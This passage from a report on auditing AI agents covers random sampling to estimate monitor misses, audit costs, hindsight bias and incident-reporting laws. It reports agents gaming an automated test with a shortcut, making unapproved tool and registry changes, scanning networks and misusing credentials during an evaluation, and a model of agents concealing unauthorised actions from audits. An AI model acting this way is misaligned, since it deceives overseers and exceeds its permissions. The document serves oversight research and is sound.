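One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent instead used one fly with plenty of data to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted range and passed the automated test. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

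Zhang and colleagues faced the same problem when they chose clean runs for training AgentForesight. A run can succeed despite an error because another agent recovers from it or because the scoring is lenient.

Once an audit has found a new kind of failure, the operator can often check for it with little effort. The biology lab could add a test in which the fly with the most data moves differently from the others. The Cincinnati lab could compare its skills folder with its registry every day, which would take seconds and reveal any mismatch. Cuadros and Maiga recommend that audits routinely cover both. The new rule should be broader than the incident that prompted it. For example, a rule against unapproved changes to the registry would cover the next tool an agent favors as well as the Google tool, which a ban on the Google tool would not.

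Another task in Passi and Singh shows that a quick check during the work can catch some errors and miss others. The task was to label the moments when a walking fly's leg was on the ground. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right legs, which should move in alternation. If they don't, something went wrong before the labelling started. But Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that passes data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs without errors and the plot still looks right.

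Passi and Singh conclude that monitoring during a run is even harder than auditing, because people face the same excess of information but have to interpret it before the agent moves on. They recommend showing people a few cues they can act on instead of a complete log. The fieldwork supports their claims about auditing better than those about monitoring, since the lab's team examined finished runs and did not watch agents continuously. The fieldwork also concerns human reviewers, who read far more slowly than an AI overseer.

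### Estimating misses with random checks

An audit that starts from an alarm or a complaint examines an incident that somebody has already noticed. A complaint can show that the monitor missed something, but to estimate how often that happens, an operator has to check a random sample of the runs that the monitor did not flag. METR's completeness test at OpenAI used the same principle.

Consider again the company with a million transcripts, of which 10,000 contain misconduct, and a reviewer with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. The reviewer leaves 942,500 transcripts unflagged, and 2,000 of these, or about one in 470, contain misconduct. The company does not know that number, but it can estimate it:

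missed cases ≈ unflagged transcripts × (bad transcripts in the sample ÷ sample size).

If people read 10,000 unflagged transcripts and find misconduct in 21, they can estimate that the reviewer missed about 1,980 cases among all 942,500 unflagged transcripts (942,500 × 21/10,000). Because of sampling error, the plausible range is roughly 1,200 to 3,000. Given the 8,000 correct flags, the reviewer's recall is then between 73% and 87%. This measures recall directly on the company's own work, which tests on artificial misconduct can't do.

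Reading the sample would also take one person most of a year, at ten minutes per transcript. A sample of 1,000 transcripts would take about a month, but it would have a 12% chance of containing no misconduct. A reviewer who found none could still have missed as many as 2,800 cases.

The company can learn more from the same effort by sampling some groups more heavily, such as agents with broad permissions or transcripts that scored just below the flagging threshold. It has to pick runs at random within each group and scale up each group's result separately. Otherwise, it would treat the riskiest runs as typical and overestimate the number of misses.

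Reviewers also miss some misconduct. If they recognise only 80% of the misconduct they read, the true number is 25% higher than the estimate. Some misconduct leaves no sign in a transcript, so the operator should also pick machines at random and compare their files with earlier copies. This check could have found the Cincinnati directories even if nobody had known about the installation.

Random checks might also deter misconduct, but this is less certain. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*, describes an economic model by Joshua Gans and Richard Holden in which an agent can take an unauthorised action and then try to hide it. In the model, more frequent audits deter some violations but lead the agent to hide the others more thoroughly. This is a theoretical prediction, and it applies only to agents that respond to the chance of an audit. If it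 does apply, better concealment would also make the estimates less reliable, because audits would find fewer misses and this would look like an improvement. This is another reason to keep records out of the agent's reach.

### When an audit comes too late or costs too much

An audit can't undo irreversible harm, the h in the loss model, so even a perfect audit leaves a loss of 20 × 5 = 100.

If all the harm were irreversible, with h at 15 and c at zero, audits would save nothing in the first year. But if their findings stopped a quarter of the incidents that would otherwise get through, the next year's loss would fall from 300 to 225. For payments and leaks of secrets, an operator should therefore spend on approval gates first and use audits to improve the gates.

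The time and effort that audits take are a serious objection to them, even when the agents' task is simple. Passi and Singh cite a study in which the five agents of Magentic-One had to find the two US presidential birthplaces that lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words. At 250 words a minute, reading them once takes about half an hour. Other relevant records, such as tool calls and the agents' memory, may be stored elsewhere, and an auditor may still be unable to tell why an agent changed its strategy.

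Operators can limit the cost by auditing in stages. Software can cheaply compare the system state before and after an incident. People then need to read transcripts only if the comparison finds something unexpected, or if the agent could have done harm that leaves no trace in the files. In the loss model, a full audit that costs 12 has a net loss of 3 at first, and operators recover that loss only if the audit prevents later incidents.

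Audits also take staff time. Passi and Singh warn that organisations often make users responsible for oversight without giving them the time, authority or information to carry it out. They use Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zones" for people who take the blame for failures that others caused. If an operator adds audits to an already full workload, the audits will probably be superficial.

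### Hindsight and false comfort

People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was. The alarm was ambiguous when OpenAI decided on 27 June to let the evaluation continue, though the decision looks plainly wrong now. An auditor could show the same alarm, mixed with alarms from harmless runs, to staff who don't know the outcome. If most of them also let the run continue, replacing the people who made the decision would not help, and the company should change what staff see or the rule they follow.

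Rules written after an incident need a similar test. A rule that paused any evaluation in which agents scan a network would have caught the June activity, but it would probably also stop most other cybersecurity evaluations. Running a proposed rule on past harmless transcripts shows how many false alarms it would have raised.

An audit can also make an operator feel safer than it should. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, argues that operators can come to treat the repair of a service as enough reason to restart work, even though the failure may have revealed a wider problem. This fits what happened in early July, when OpenAI fixed the package store and resumed its evaluations. Singh compares this pattern to the sociologist Diane Vaughan's account of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, in which each decision to accept a technical problem made the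 next problem easier to accept.

Part of the difficulty was that different groups saw different problems. Someone reading transcripts would have seen a model behaving oddly, a security tool would have logged unusual use of credentials, and the people running the package store were dealing with an outage. An audit of the outage alone could have been entirely accurate and still have supported the wrong decision. Singh therefore wants a safety team to review the research and security staff's findings together before work restarts. The team could refuse to allow the restart and would have to record its reasons. OpenAI says it is clarifying who can stop evaluations and authorise them to resume.

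Outside investigations carry the same risk. Singh points out that METR's agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes from review. Readers might easily assume the fixes are adequate because an independent report exists, although METR did not assess them.

### What the law requires

Most of the new laws for developers of the largest AI models require them to report serious incidents quickly. These laws cover searching for the full extent of the damage in much less detail.

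California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives these developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The report has to give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it briefly in plain words and state whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. It need not include an inventory of the damage. The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It includes, for example, a loss of control that causes death or injury and certain kinds of deception by a model against its developer. The intrusion at Hugging Face injured nobody and grew out of a hacking evaluation, so it may not qualify.

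New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. With a short deadline, the authorities learn of an incident sooner, but developers have little time to find out what happened. Even in the small Cincinnati case, the full damage came to light only after three days. Developers should therefore follow their first report with a fuller one.

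The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An annual audit could reveal that a company handles incidents badly, but it may come months after an incident, when some of the evidence is gone.

The EU comes closest to requiring an account of the damage. Under Article 73 of its AI Act, a provider of a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident, generally within 15 days, then investigate it, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A rule like this would discourage the kind of hasty repair that erased the agents' message board at OpenAI. However, an amendment in July 2026 postponed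 the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to document and report serious incidents. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, their reports should cover the resulting harm, the chain of events and a root-cause analysis.

In the United States, a proposed federal law, the FRONTIER Act, would make independent verification mandatory, and Singh notes that OpenAI supports this provision.

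These laws mainly bind the companies that develop AI, so an organisation that only uses agents, like the Cincinnati lab, has to arrange its own access to evidence. Passi and Singh recommend that such organisations adopt an agent only if they get access to logs, a right to independent assessment and clear retention periods. They also want organisations to agree in advance on a definition of an incident that covers unauthorised tool use and unsound methods as well as security breaches. A small lab has little power to negotiate such terms with Google or Anthropic, but it can keep its own logs and backups.
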